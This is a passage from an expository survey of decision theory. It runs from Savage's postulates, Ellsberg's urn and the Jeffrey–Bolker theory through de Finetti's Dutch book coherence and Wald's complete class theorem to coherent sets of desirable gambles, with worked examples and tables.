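- P4: if the agent would rather stake a prize on event A than on event B, it would do so for every choice of a better prize for winning and a worse one for losing.
- P5: the agent strictly prefers some outcome to another.
- P6: if f is strictly better than g, then for any outcome there is a division of the states into finitely many events so small that putting this outcome on any one of them, in either act, leaves f better.
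- P7: if f is at least as good as each result that g might yield, then f is at least as good as g, and likewise with "at most". The same holds when the comparison is confined to an event.

We derive the probabilities first. P4 allows us to call A at least as likely as B when the agent weakly prefers a bet on A to a bet on B with the same prizes. By P1, this relation is complete and transitive. P2 makes it additive. If C overlaps neither A nor B, the agent must rank bets on "A or C" and "B or C" as it ranks bets on A and B, because both of the larger bets pay if C occurs. P6 lets us assign numerical probabilities, because it allows us to divide the states into as many equally likely events as we like. If there are 1,000 of them, and an event is at least as likely as 412 together but less likely than 413, its probability is at least 0.412 and less than 0.413.

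Savage used the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to obtain the utilities. With probabilities available, every act with finitely many results induces a lottery. He proved that the agent is indifferent between acts that induce the same lottery and that its preferences over these lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so the theorem applies. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, show that the utilities can be obtained without the theorem. For an outcome between the best and the worst, they find an event such that the agent is indifferent between the outcome and a bet that yields the best result on the event and the worst elsewhere. The probability of that event is the outcome's utility. They then replace each result of an act with such a bet, confined to the event where the result occurs, and P2 ensures that each replacement leaves the agent indifferent.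 The final act has only the best and worst outcomes as results, as in the proof for lotteries.

P7 extends the formula to acts with infinitely many possible results. Lorenz Hartmann proved in 2020 that P3 is redundant once P7 is included in the axioms, but P3 is still needed if every act has finitely many results.

Any expected-utility maximiser with at least one strict preference satisfies P1 to P5, but it can violate P6. An agent that faces a single coin toss does so, for example, because two states cannot be divided into smaller and smaller events. Abdellaoui and Wakker state that, for acts with finitely many results and given P6, the first five postulates hold if and only if there is an expected-utility representation whose probabilities are finely divisible, so that an event of probability q contains events of every smaller probability. Savage's postulates are therefore logically equivalent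 to this special kind of expected-utility maximisation.

Without P6, the first five postulates do not guarantee probabilities at all. Wakker (1996), in *The sure-thing principle and the comonotonic sure-thing principle*, adapts an example that Charles Kraft and colleagues published in 1959. There are five states and two outcomes, a prize and nothing. Among the agent's preferences are these:

| Worse bet: prize in states | Better bet: prize in states |
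|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 4 |
| 1, 4 | 2, 3 |
| 3, 4 | 1, 5 |
| 2, 5 | 1, 3, 4 |

No probabilities for the states can match these preferences. They would have to make the total for the left column smaller than the total for the right, but each column contains states 1, 3 and 4 twice and states 2 and 5 once, so the totals are equal. Wakker gives a complete ranking of all 32 bets that includes these four preferences and satisfies P2 and P4.

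### Deriving independence from the sure-thing principle, and the reverse

To compare independence with P2 directly, suppose that the states have given probabilities, that acts can induce every lottery, and that the agent is indifferent between acts that induce the same lottery.

Take a fair coin and write (X, Z) for an act that leads to lottery X on heads and lottery Z on tails. It induces the mixture ½X + ½Z. Suppose the agent weakly prefers ½X + ½Z to ½Y + ½Z, so that (X, Z) ≽ (Y, Z). Then:

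1. The two acts share Z on tails. By P2 we can replace it with X, so (X, X) ≽ (Y, X).
2. We can also replace it with Y, so (X, Y) ≽ (Y, Y).
3. (Y, X) and (X, Y) induce the same lottery, so the agent is indifferent between them.
4. By transitivity, (X, X) ≽ (Y, Y). These acts induce X and Y, so X ≽ Y.

If the agent strictly prefers ½Y + ½Z instead, the same steps with X and Y swapped give Y ≻ X. Since preferences are complete, X ≽ Y holds exactly when ½X + ½Z ≽ ½Y + ½Z, which is independence for even mixtures.

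Step 3 fails for a biased coin, because (X, Y) and (Y, X) then induce different lotteries. If we replace the coin with n equally likely events, we can exchange X for Y on one event at a time, which covers every mixture with rational proportions. For other proportions we need continuity. Suppose an agent chooses among lotteries over Cardiff and Amsterdam in which the chance of Cardiff has the form a + b√2, with a and b rational, and values each lottery at a. These values add across separate events, as chances do, so the agent satisfies P2. It prefers Cardiff (value 1) to Amsterdam (value 0). But a chance of √2/2, about 71 per cent, of Cardiff also has value 0. The agent is therefore indifferent once we mix each city with Amsterdam in that proportion, which violates independence.

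The converse is easier. Suppose f and g share their results outside an event of probability p. Let X and Y be the lotteries they induce within the event, and let Z be the one they share outside it. Then f induces pX + (1−p)Z and g induces pY + (1−p)Z. If p > 0, independence implies that f ≽ g if and only if X ≽ Y. Changing the shared results replaces Z with some Z′ but leaves X and Y the same, so the ranking of f and g doesn't change. If p is 0, both acts induce the same lottery, so they tie whatever the shared results are.

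So under these assumptions, independence and P2 are equivalent once each act is translated into the lottery it induces. Fishburn and Wakker reach the same result by a longer route and call it less elementary than people have sometimes thought, because the step from P2 to independence uses both equally likely events and continuity. P2 guarantees only that the agent's ranking of X and Y on heads does not depend on what happens on tails. That ranking could still differ from the one the agent would have if X and Y were the whole choice, so an argument that uses P2 to ignore tails and treat heads as a plain choice between X and Y has a gap. Fishburn and Wakker find a gap of this type in a derivation that Friedman and Savage sketched in 1952.

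Borglin (1992), in *Savage's Independence Axiom and the Von Neumann-Morgenstern Substitution Axiom*, states the missing premise, which is that the agent's preferences conditional on an event also depend only on the induced lotteries, and rank them as the unconditional preferences do. With this premise, the equivalence holds without continuity. The agent with the √2 rule violates the premise, because it no longer cares whether it goes to Cardiff or Amsterdam conditional on an event of probability √2/2.

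When no probabilities are given, P2 is much weaker. Fishburn and Wakker point out that with three or more events that matter, and standard continuity, it is equivalent to an additive representation, in which the value of an act is a sum of one term per event and the terms may come from unrelated functions. The agent with the umbrella and the ice cream has preferences of this form. The other postulates are needed to write each term as a probability multiplied by a utility, with the same utility function for every event.

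### P2 and P3 as dominance conditions

Savage motivated both P2 and P3 with a story. A businessman considering a property would buy it if he knew the Democrat would win the next election, and he would also buy it if he knew the Republican would win, so he should buy it without knowing who will win. Savage called this reasoning the sure-thing principle and left it informal, though most authors now use the name for P2 alone. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, work out how the story relates to the two postulates. Given P1, and for acts with finitely many results, they prove that each is equivalent to a dominance condition:

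- P2 holds if and only if the agent can reason event by event. Divide the states into finitely many events, and suppose that on each of them f is at least as good as g when both acts have some fixed common results elsewhere. Then f is at least as good as g overall, and strictly better if it is strictly better on any of the events.
- P3 holds if and only if the agent can reason result by result. Suppose that f and g each have a single result on each event, and that f's is always at least as good. Then f is at least as good as g overall, and strictly better if its result is strictly better on a non-null event.

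The proof from P2 replaces f's results with g's on one event at a time. By P2, each replacement makes the act no better, whatever the act yields on the other events, and transitivity links the steps. Savage had already proved this direction. He had also proved the equivalence for P3, but he assumed P2, and Baccelli and Hartmann show that this assumption is unnecessary.

Neither P2 nor P3 implies the other, but both require that when two acts each have a single outcome on an event and share their results elsewhere, their ranking must not depend on the shared results. P2 extends this requirement to acts whose results vary within the event, and P3 extends it from one event to another. Because of this overlap, P3 can be replaced in Savage's theorem by a condition that looks far weaker. The agent need only weakly prefer f to g whenever f's worst result is at least as good as g's best, and strictly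 prefer f if its result is also strictly better on some non-null event. Anscombe and Aumann's monotonicity can be weakened similarly.

These results give P2 a more attractive form, but one can still reject it. The businessman's reasoning assumes that for each election result he has a ranking of the acts that does not depend on what would happen if the election went the other way, and someone who rejects P2 rejects that assumption.

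### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg published the best-known challenge to P2 in 1961. An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and the agent compares four bets:

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| On red | £100 | £0 | £0 |
| On black | £0 | £100 | £0 |
| On red or yellow | £100 | £0 | £100 |
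| On black or yellow | £0 | £100 | £100 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. In both cases they choose the bet whose chance of winning they know, 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black or yellow. These choices violate P2. The first two bets both pay £0 on yellow, and the last two are the same bets with that £0 changed to £100, so anyone who prefers red to black must also prefer red or yellow to black or yellow. No probabilities fit the common choices either, because the first preference requires black to be less likely than red and the second requires it to be more likely.

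The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not constrain these choices, because they apply to lotteries with given probabilities, and a bet on black is not one. An agent can obey all four axioms and still make the common choices, which violate Savage's axioms. Suppose it values each act at the lowest expected utility that any possible mix of balls would give, with a utility of 1 for £100 and 0 for nothing. Red is then worth 1/3, black 0, red or yellow 1/3, and black or yellow 2/3. A roulette lottery has only one expected utility, so the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility and satisfies the four axioms.

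It violates Anscombe and Aumann's too. The agent values a bet on black and a bet on yellow at 0 each, so it is indifferent between them. By independence, it should also be indifferent between the bet on black and an even mixture of the two. But the mixture gives a 1/2 chance of winning if the ball is black or yellow, so the overall chance of winning is 1/3 whatever the proportion of black to yellow, and the agent values the mixture at 1/3. Independence for acts therefore rules out a concern for known chances that independence for lotteries allows.

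An agent can also violate P2 even though its probabilities are coherent. In 1992 Mark Machina and David Schmeidler described agents who assign a probability to every event and care only about the lottery that an act induces, but who need not rank lotteries by expected utility. The rank-dependent agent from the last section is one example. It values a lottery at 0.7 × (chance of Bangkok or Cardiff)² + 0.3 × (chance of Cardiff)². Suppose it chooses between two tickets that depend on a fair coin. On heads, the first ticket yields Bangkok, and the second yields an 80 per cent chance of Cardiff and a 20 per cent chance of Amsterdam. On tails, both yield the same city.

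| City on tails | First ticket | Second ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0.175 | 0.16 |
| Cardiff | 0.775 | 0.81 |

The agent prefers the first ticket when tails means Amsterdam and the second when tails means Cardiff, which violates P2. It satisfies P3, because a better result on a non-null event always raises the value. It would never make the common choices on Ellsberg's urn, because it would have a definite probability for black. The choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais, which a later section discusses, violate P2 in the same way, and every probability in them is known.

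So P2 rules out both Ellsberg's choosers, who have no probabilities that fit their bets, and Machina and Schmeidler's agents, who have such probabilities but do not use them to average utilities.

### Savage's axioms and strict dominance

In his main text, Savage treated every set of states as an event. The 2026 forum post *Savage’s Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, which includes proofs developed jointly with Jingni Yang, argues that this leads to a conflict with strict dominance. Strict dominance requires an agent to strictly prefer act f to act g if f is at least as good as g in every state and strictly better throughout some non-null event.

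Suppose the states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. Under P6, every event with a positive probability q contains an event of probability q/2. A single state contains no smaller event except the empty one, so its probability must be 0. Let act g yield nothing in any state, and let act f yield £1/n in state n. Assume that the utility of a sum of money approaches the utility of nothing as the sum shrinks. For any positive amount, f yields more than that amount in only finitely many states, which have a total probability of 0. The expected utility of f therefore exceeds that of g by less than any positive number, so the two are equal. The agent is then indifferent between nothing and a gain that it is certain to receive.

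This does not contradict Baccelli and Hartmann's result about P3, because their dominance condition covers only acts that have a single result on each of finitely many events, and f has infinitely many results. The example depends on a probability that is only finitely additive. The probability that one of two mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities, but this rule does not extend to infinitely many events, since each single state has probability 0 and all the states together have probability 1.

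With uncountably many states, the post's proof of the conflict assumes the axiom of constructibility, which concerns which sets exist and goes beyond standard set theory. According to the post, Wakker proved in 1993 that Savage's axioms usually imply violations of strict stochastic dominance, which compares the lotteries that acts induce, and Maxwell Stinchcombe gave an example with countably many states in 1997. The new claim is that every probability that Savage's axioms allow on the full domain has this defect, not just specially constructed ones.

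We can fix this by restricting events to a family of sets of states that is closed under complements and countable unions, and requiring countable additivity, so that the addition rule also holds for an infinite sequence of separate events. If f is then better than g on an event of positive probability, there is some n for which f's utility is higher by more than 1/n on a part of that event with positive probability, and f's expected utility is higher. Abdellaoui and Wakker give the exact extra condition on preferences. For any sequence of events, each contained in the one before and with no state common to all of them, an act that is better than the worse of two prizes must eventually be better than a bet that pays the better prize on one of these events and the worse prize otherwise. The condition fails in the numbered example because the events "state n or later" form such a sequence,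 but each has probability 1 however large n is.

The post's author thinks the repair sacrifices significant generality, because the argument for expected utility then covers only some acts, fewer than Savage intended. As Abdellaoui and Wakker note, however, Savage himself pointed out that his theorem holds on the restricted family of events, so the restriction leaves his representation intact. The clash only makes the agent indifferent between the better act and the worse one, which does not force a bad choice. As the post's author says, whether anyone could exploit this indifference depends on further assumptions about trade.

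### Jeffrey and Bolker: preferences over propositions

Savage's states must be independent of what the agent does. Suppose a student would rather spend the month before an exam idle than revising, whether she passes or fails. If "pass" and "fail" are the states, idleness is better in both, but this overlooks the fact that revision makes passing more likely. Savage's theory needs other states, such as the questions on the paper, together with acts that combine them with results in every possible way. Jeffrey's theory needs neither. The student has preferences over propositions, including "I revise" and "I stay idle", and values each by what she would expect if it were true. The value V of "A or B", where A and B cannot both be true, is a weighted average:

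V(A or B) = [P(A)·V(A) + P(B)·V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The value of "I revise" is then the average of the values of "I revise and pass" and "I revise and fail", weighted by their probabilities given that she revises. Critics object that these probabilities can reflect a correlation between an act and a result that the act does not cause. Causal decision theory developed from this objection.

Bolker proved that such a P and V exist if the agent's preferences satisfy five conditions:

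- The propositions are closed under negation and under "or", even for infinitely many propositions, and every proposition except the contradiction can be split into more specific ones. The agent has preferences over all of them except the contradiction.
- Preferences are complete and transitive.
- Averaging: if A and B are incompatible and A is better than B, then "A or B" ranks strictly between them. If A and B tie, "A or B" ties with both.
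- Impartiality: suppose that A and B are incompatible and tie, and that "A or C" ties with "B or C" for some C that is incompatible with both and doesn't tie with them. Then the same holds for every such C.
- Continuity: if a chain of ever weaker or ever stronger propositions approaches A, and A ranks strictly between two others, then so do the propositions in the chain from some point on.

Averaging plays a role similar to independence, which also implies that a mixture ranks between its components. But the agent's own probabilities fix the proportions in a disjunction, so it cannot choose them as it can in a lottery. When A and B are equally good and C is better or worse, the agent is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C" exactly when it considers A and B equally likely. Impartiality therefore requires that if this indifference holds for one such C, it holds for every such C.

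The theorem leaves more freedom than Savage's, which yields a unique probability and a utility function unique up to a positive affine transformation. If we set the value of the tautology at 0, then for any number c that keeps 1 + cV(A) positive for every A, the pair

P′(A) = P(A)·(1 + cV(A)) and V′(A) = V(A) / (1 + cV(A))

also satisfies the averaging formula and ranks all propositions in the same order. With c = 1/2, for example, three propositions that cover all possibilities might get these numbers:

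| | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good year | 1/4 | 1 | 3/8 | 2/3 |
| Ordinary year | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Bad year | 1/4 | −1 | 1/8 | −2 |

"Good or ordinary" gets 1/3 from the first pair and 2/7 from the second, "ordinary or bad" gets −1/3 and −2/5, and "good or bad" gets 0 from both. Preferences between propositions therefore cannot distinguish an agent that thinks good and bad years equally likely from one that thinks good years three times as likely as bad ones but minds bad years more. They do not always determine even which of two events is more likely. The probability is unique only if V has neither an upper nor a lower bound, since any c other than 0 would then make 1 + cV(A) negative for some proposition. Savage's postulates, including P7, instead require a utility function that is bounded both above and below.

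The philosopher James Joyce restored uniqueness in 1999 by giving the agent a second basic relation, "at least as likely as", with axioms that link it to preference. The agent's judgements of likelihood then determine which of the table's two columns of probabilities applies, but the probabilities no longer come from preferences alone.

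## Avoiding sure loss: de Finetti's coherence, Dutch books and the complete class theorem

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti derived probabilities from prices. He published the idea in 1931 and developed it in *La prévision* (1937). In his theory, a gamble assigns a gain or loss of money to each state. An agent's fair price for a gamble is the certain amount of money that the agent values as much as the gamble. The agent will buy the gamble at or below this price and sell it at or above this price.

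If the agent buys gamble f at price P, its net gain in state s is f(s) − P. If it sells f at that price, its net gain is P − f(s). A Dutch book is a finite set of such purchases and sales, in any quantities, that loses the agent money in every state. The agent is coherent, or avoids sure loss, if its prices allow no Dutch book.

### A Dutch book on the weather

Suppose a bet on rain pays £1 if it rains, a bet on no rain pays £1 if it stays dry, and an agent's fair prices for them are £0.60 and £0.50. Someone sells it both bets:

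| | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on rain, bought for £0.60 | +£0.40 | −£0.60 |
| Bet on no rain, bought for £0.50 | −£0.50 | +£0.50 |
| Both bets | −£0.10 | −£0.10 |

The agent has paid £1.10 for a certain return of £1. Prices that are too low also expose the agent to a sure loss. If they were £0.40 and £0.50, someone could buy both bets from the agent, which would receive £0.90 and owe £1 whatever the weather. Only prices that add up to £1 avoid both losses.

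The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* constructs a similar sure loss for violations of each axiom of probability. An agent with a negative price for a bet will pay someone to take it, and may then owe the winnings as well. An agent whose price for a certain £1 is not £1 will either sell it for less or buy it for more. Suppose that A and B cannot both happen, and that the agent's price for a bet on "A or B" is less than the sum of its prices for A and for B. It will buy the two separate bets and sell the combined one. The winnings cancel in every state, so the agent loses the difference in price. If its price for the combined bet is more than the sum, it loses the difference through the reverse trades.

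Hájek points out in *Dutch Book Arguments* that the argument also needs the converse, that prices obeying the axioms allow no Dutch book. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved this in 1955.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose there are finitely many states and the agent has fair prices for finitely many gambles. Then the prices avoid sure loss if and only if we can assign probabilities to the states so that each price is the expected value of its gamble.

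If such probabilities exist, every purchase or sale at a fair price has an expected net gain of zero, and so does any combination of them. A combination that lost money in every state would have a negative expected gain, so no such combination exists.

For the other direction, write the net result of a set of trades as a point with one coordinate for each state. Let L be the set of all points that the agent can reach by trading at its fair prices, and let N be the set of points whose coordinates are all negative. Avoiding sure loss means that L and N have no point in common. The proof then has four steps:

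1. Both sets are convex, which means that they contain the whole line segment between any two of their points. By the separating-hyperplane theorem, a flat boundary can be drawn between two convex sets with no common point. Here it passes through the origin, because L contains the origin and N comes arbitrarily close to it. There are therefore weights p₁, …, pₙ, not all zero, such that the weighted sum of coordinates is at least 0 for every point of L and at most 0 for every point of N.
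2. No weight is negative. If p₁ were negative, a point of N with a huge loss in state 1 and tiny losses elsewhere would have a positive weighted sum. We can therefore divide the weights by their total to turn them into probabilities.
3. The agent can reverse any set of trades, so if g is in L, then −g is too. Both have a weighted sum of at least 0, so the sum for g is exactly 0.
4. Buying one unit of f at its fair price P is a point of L. Its weighted sum, p₁(f(1) − P) + … + pₙ(f(n) − P), is therefore 0, which makes P the expected value of f.

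With two states, L and N are sets of points in a plane. At prices of £0.60 and £0.40, buying the bet on rain gives the point (0.40, −0.60) and buying the other bet gives (−0.40, 0.60). Both points lie on one line through the origin, so L is that line. It does not meet N, and it is perpendicular to (0.6, 0.4), the agent's probabilities. At prices of £0.60 and £0.50, the points are (0.40, −0.60) and (−0.50, 0.50), which do not lie on one line through the origin. Their combinations fill the plane, so L includes N, the region where both coordinates are negative.

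The prices may not fully determine the probabilities. For example, if the states are rain, snow and dry weather, and the agent has a price only for rain, the remaining probability can be divided between the other two states in any way.

Avoiding sure loss also permits an agent to set a price of zero for a bet on something possible, such as rain. The agent would then give the bet away, gaining nothing and losing money if it rained. This is a dominated strategy, though not a sure loss. Wakker and Zank use a stricter form of de Finetti's condition, under which a gamble must be strictly preferred to another if it is at least as good in every state and better in one, so every state gets a positive probability.

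### De Finetti's conditions as axioms for preference

Diecidue and Wakker (2002), in *Dutch books*, restate the condition without an opponent. They define a book as a list of preferences, f₁ ≽ g₁, f₂ ≽ g₂, …, such that the f's together pay less than the g's in every state. The agent finds each replacement of a g by its f acceptable, but making all of them would make the agent poorer for certain. Unlike the money pumps discussed in a later section, a book involves no sequence of offers. It shows only that the preferences are inconsistent, and the agent need not actually lose anything.

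Diecidue and Wakker prove that, for an agent with complete and transitive preferences and a fair price for every gamble, the following are equivalent:

- The agent ranks gambles by their expected value under some probability.
- There is no book.
- The preferences satisfy strict monotonicity (a gamble that pays more in every state is better) and additivity (if f ≽ g, then f + h ≽ g + h for every gamble h).

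A violation of additivity produces a book. Suppose that an agent has f ≽ g but g + h ≻ f + h. Let x be the fair price of g + h and y the fair price of f + h. The agent then prefers x to y, so x must be greater than y, because preferring the smaller of two certain sums would already expose it to a book. Let the agent replace g with f, f + h with y, and x with g + h. It finds each exchange acceptable, but in total it gives up g + f + h + x and receives f + y + g + h, so it loses x − y in every state.

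Each von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom has a counterpart among de Finetti's conditions. Both sets include transitivity. Wakker and Zank note that assuming every gamble has a fair price amounts to assuming completeness and continuity. Additivity corresponds to independence, but it involves adding a common gamble to both options rather than mixing both with a common lottery. Diecidue and Wakker, like many earlier authors, think additivity is the most important condition, although de Finetti's own discussions emphasised monotonicity.

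### The linear scale and payment in lottery tickets

An agent has more reason to change her preference between two options when a common gamble is added to both than when one is mixed into both, because the added gamble can change how much she needs further money. Hájek imagines someone who needs $1 for the bus home. Two bets that would each pay part of the fare are worth little to her separately but a lot together. But the Dutch book argument assumes that the value of a set of bets is the sum of their separate values, which philosophers call the package principle.

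An agent can satisfy every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom and still violate this principle. In an example from Diecidue and Wakker, an agent prefers $9 for certain to a bet that pays $20 if a coin lands heads, and also to a bet that pays $20 if it lands tails. These preferences form a book, since the two bets together pay $20 and the two certain sums only $18. Yet an expected-utility maximiser has these preferences if its utility for money is the square root of the amount, because √9 is 3 and ½√20 is about 2.2. If it held both bets, it would be certain of $20 and would refuse to exchange them for $18. The argument for trading each bet away works only if the agent's attitude to one bet does not depend on whether it holds the other, and this agent's does.

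One reply is to keep the stakes small. Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011), in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, note that de Finetti's condition is equivalent to a version that limits the size of gains and losses, and that we can set the limit low enough for utility to be nearly linear within it. This works for smooth utility functions but not for the traveller who needs exactly $1. Another reply is to state the bets in units of utility. Hájek objects that theorists usually define utility through a representation theorem, which also yields the agent's probabilities, so the Dutch book argument would be redundant.

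Payment in lottery tickets, which the statistician Cedric Smith proposed in 1961, requires weaker assumptions than payment in money. Suppose an agent prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam, and will go to Cardiff if they win a 100-ticket draw and to Amsterdam otherwise. Each ticket adds one percentage point to the chance of Cardiff, so there is no threshold like the bus fare, and by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem the utility of a set of tickets is proportional to their number. A sure loss of tickets therefore lowers the agent's chance of Cardiff in every state.

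This repair brings de Finetti's theory close to Anscombe and Aumann's, because a gamble paid in tickets is an Anscombe–Aumann act with only two outcomes. Averaging two such gambles state by state is their mixing operation, and additivity becomes their independence axiom for acts. So someone who rejects that axiom still has a reason to reject additivity. In Ellsberg's example, the agent that judges each act by its worst possible expected utility values a bet paying 90 tickets on black at 0 tickets, the same bet on yellow at 0, and the same bet on "black or yellow" at 60. There is a book against this agent in Diecidue and Wakker's sense, since it would give up the first two bets for nothing and give up 60 tickets for the third, which pays the same as the first two together. The agent can answer that black and yellow hedge each other, so holding both bets removes a risk that each carries alone.

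Diecidue and Wakker take this answer seriously and study a weaker condition, which excludes only Dutch books whose gambles never hedge one another. In such a book, if one gamble pays more in state A than in state B, no other gamble pays less in A than in B. They prove that this condition characterises a rank-dependent rule, in which the weights of events need not add up like probabilities. They regard the rule mainly as a description of how people choose, not as a standard of good choice.

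### Taking either side, and pricing everything

Step 3 of the proof requires the agent to be willing to reverse any trade. Suppose it will pay up to £0.40 for a bet on rain and up to £0.50 for one on no rain, but will not sell at those prices. Then the prices add up to only £0.90, but nobody can exploit the shortfall. De Finetti assumed that an agent unwilling to buy a bet at some price must be willing to sell it at that price. The theory of desirable gambles, the subject of the next section, drops this assumption.

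A real agent can also decline to bet. Vicig and Seidenfeld report that de Finetti and Savage conceded in 1962 that nobody is willing to accept all the bets the theory requires. De Finetti treated the bets as a way to define probability for an idealised agent who has thought the matter through. Many philosophers therefore see a Dutch book as a sign of inconsistency rather than a financial danger. An agent with prices of £0.60 and £0.50 in effect values the same certain £1 at £1 when it is offered whole and at £1.10 when it is offered in two parts. This reading avoids a problem that Hájek points out. Whenever an agent's prices allow a sure loss, the reverse trades would bring it a sure gain, so the possibility of losing cannot be the whole objection to such prices.

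Requiring a fair price for every gamble rules out preferential gaps. An agent with a gap may have a range of prices at which it will neither buy nor sell a gamble, and no single amount that it values exactly as much as the gamble. De Finetti and Savage thought that such a range reflects missing information about the agent's opinion. They compared it with a triangle of which we know only the longest and shortest sides. We can then only give limits for the area, but the triangle still has a definite area. Defenders of incomplete preferences dispute that opinions are like triangles in this respect, and an argument that assumes a fair price for every gamble cannot help to settle the dispute.

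### From prices to beliefs, but not to utilities

The Dutch book argument also needs a link between beliefs and prices to reach a conclusion about beliefs. The usual link is that an agent who believes in rain to degree 0.6 has a fair price of £0.60 for a bet that pays £1 if it rains. The philosopher Brian Hedden objected in 2013 that an agent should instead multiply the utility of each possible outcome by their degree of belief in it and add the results, even if those degrees of belief violate the probability axioms. *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* (2018) gives an example in which the two rules conflict. Someone believes in rain to degree 0.6 and in no rain to degree 0.2. Under the first rule he must sell, for £65, a bet that pays £100 if it rains, because his fair price is only £60. Under Hedden's rule he should refuse, because the sale is worth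 0.6 × (−35) + 0.2 × 65 = −8.

The same article shows that an agent that follows Hedden's rule ranks every option above the options it beats in all states if and only if its degrees of belief are probabilities multiplied by a constant greater than 0 and at most 1. The man with 0.6 and 0.2 can meet this condition, since his numbers are 0.8 times the probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, and he then chooses exactly as someone with those probabilities would. Other violations of the probability axioms still lead the agent to prefer a dominated option, even though it may never accept a Dutch book.

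Cox's theorem, which the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946, also concerns only beliefs. It shows that if degrees of belief in compound statements depend in certain ways on degrees of belief in their parts, one can rescale the degrees to obey the rules of probability.

Neither Cox's theorem nor de Finetti's can be used to derive a utility function. De Finetti's gambles pay in a single good, money or tickets, and he assumes that its value is proportional to its amount. If the gambles pay in tickets for Cardiff instead of Amsterdam, the agent's prices determine its probabilities but not how it ranks Bangkok against a 70 per cent chance of Cardiff.

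An agent can have coherent ticket prices and still violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The rank-dependent agent from earlier sections values a chance c of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, at c². Because c² increases with c, the agent wants the highest overall chance of Cardiff when the states have known probabilities. Its fair price for any gamble in tickets is then the expected number of tickets, which avoids sure loss. But the agent violates independence once Bangkok is also a possible outcome, as we saw. Coherence about bets on a single prize therefore does not imply expected utility for three or more outcomes.

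### Wald's complete class theorem

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald proved a theorem about decision rules instead of prices. A decision rule specifies an action for each observation the agent might make. Wald measured results by their loss, which we can treat as negative utility. A rule is dominated if another rule's expected loss is no higher in any state and lower in at least one.

The finite version of the theorem assumes finitely many states, observations and actions, and allows the agent to choose between rules at random. Under these conditions, every undominated rule minimises expected loss, and so maximises expected utility, for some probability distribution that gives every state positive probability. Conversely, any rule that minimises expected loss for such a distribution is undominated, because a rule that dominated it would have a lower expected loss.

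The proof again separates two convex sets. One contains the state-by-state losses that the available rules, and random choices between them, can achieve. The other contains all points with a lower loss in every state than the given undominated rule. The sets have no point in common, so a hyperplane separates them. Its weights give the probabilities of the states, though making all the weights positive takes a further step.

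Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may have an infection. The loss is 10 if she leaves an infected patient untreated, 4 if she treats a healthy one, and 0 otherwise. A test is positive for 90 per cent of infected patients and 20 per cent of healthy ones. She has four rules:

| Rule | Expected loss if infected | Expected loss if healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Always treat | 0 | 4 |
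| Treat if the test is positive | 1 | 0.8 |
| Never treat | 10 | 0 |
| Treat if the test is negative | 9 | 3.2 |

The last rule is dominated by the second. Each of the others is best for some probability of infection. Never treating is best below about 8 per cent, following the test is best from there to about 76 per cent, and always treating is best above that. A doctor who follows the test therefore acts like an expected-utility maximiser, but we can't tell from her rule which probability in that range she has, or whether she has one at all.

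The complete class theorem requires that rules can be chosen at random. Suppose three rules have losses of (0, 4), (4, 0) and (2.5, 2.5) in two states. None of the three dominates another, yet the third is never best, because whatever the probabilities of the states, one of the first two has an expected loss of at most 2. If a fair coin can decide between the first two, the expected losses are (2, 2), which dominates the third rule, and the theorem holds again.

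Which rules dominate others depends on more than the order of the losses. Replacing 2.5 with 1 would keep the order the same, but the third rule would then dominate the coin toss. The losses must therefore lie on an interval scale, and the agent must judge random choices by their expected loss. Wald's theorem assumes both conditions, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives from axioms.

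As with the umbrella and the ice cream, the probabilities depend on how losses in one state are scaled relative to losses in the other. If we doubled every loss for healthy patients, the same rules would be undominated, but each would be best for a different range of probabilities than before.

Finally, assigning numerical losses to all the results already ranks them. If the doctor has a preferential gap between leaving a patient with a slight limp and leaving him with slightly worse hearing, no numerical losses represent her preferences, so Wald's theorem does not apply and cannot show that she ought to close the gap.

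## Coherent sets of desirable gambles and their exact match with the independence axiom

De Finetti's agent needs an exact price for every gamble, and Wald's needs an exact loss for every result. In 1961, Cedric Smith suggested that de Finetti's approach could work with probabilities that the agent knows only within limits. Peter Williams turned this suggestion into a set of axioms in 1975, and Peter Walley made the theory widely known in 1991. Their agent only has to say which gambles it would rather take than refuse, and it can leave the rest undecided, so it needs no exact prices.

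### The coherence axioms

Suppose that gambles pay in units whose value to the agent is proportional to their number, such as lottery tickets. Zaffalon and Miranda (2017), in *Axiomatising Incomplete Preferences through Sets of Desirable Gambles*, call a set of desirable gambles coherent if it satisfies four axioms:

- Partial gains: a gamble that loses in no state and gains in at least one is desirable.
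- No null gain: the gamble that yields zero in every state is not desirable.
- Scaling: if f is desirable, so is λf for every positive number λ.
- Additivity: if f and g are desirable, so is f + g.

Together these axioms exclude every gamble that can lose but cannot gain. If f is such a gamble, then −f is a partial gain and therefore desirable. If f were also desirable, additivity would make their sum desirable, but the sum is zero, which is not desirable.

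This is stricter than de Finetti's coherence, which allows an agent to give away a bet on rain for nothing. Abner Shimony objected to this in 1955, and several later authors concluded that every possible event must have a positive probability. The axioms above don't require positive probabilities. An agent can in effect give rain probability 0, by refusing to pay any positive price for a bet on it, and still accept the bet as a gift and decline to give it away.

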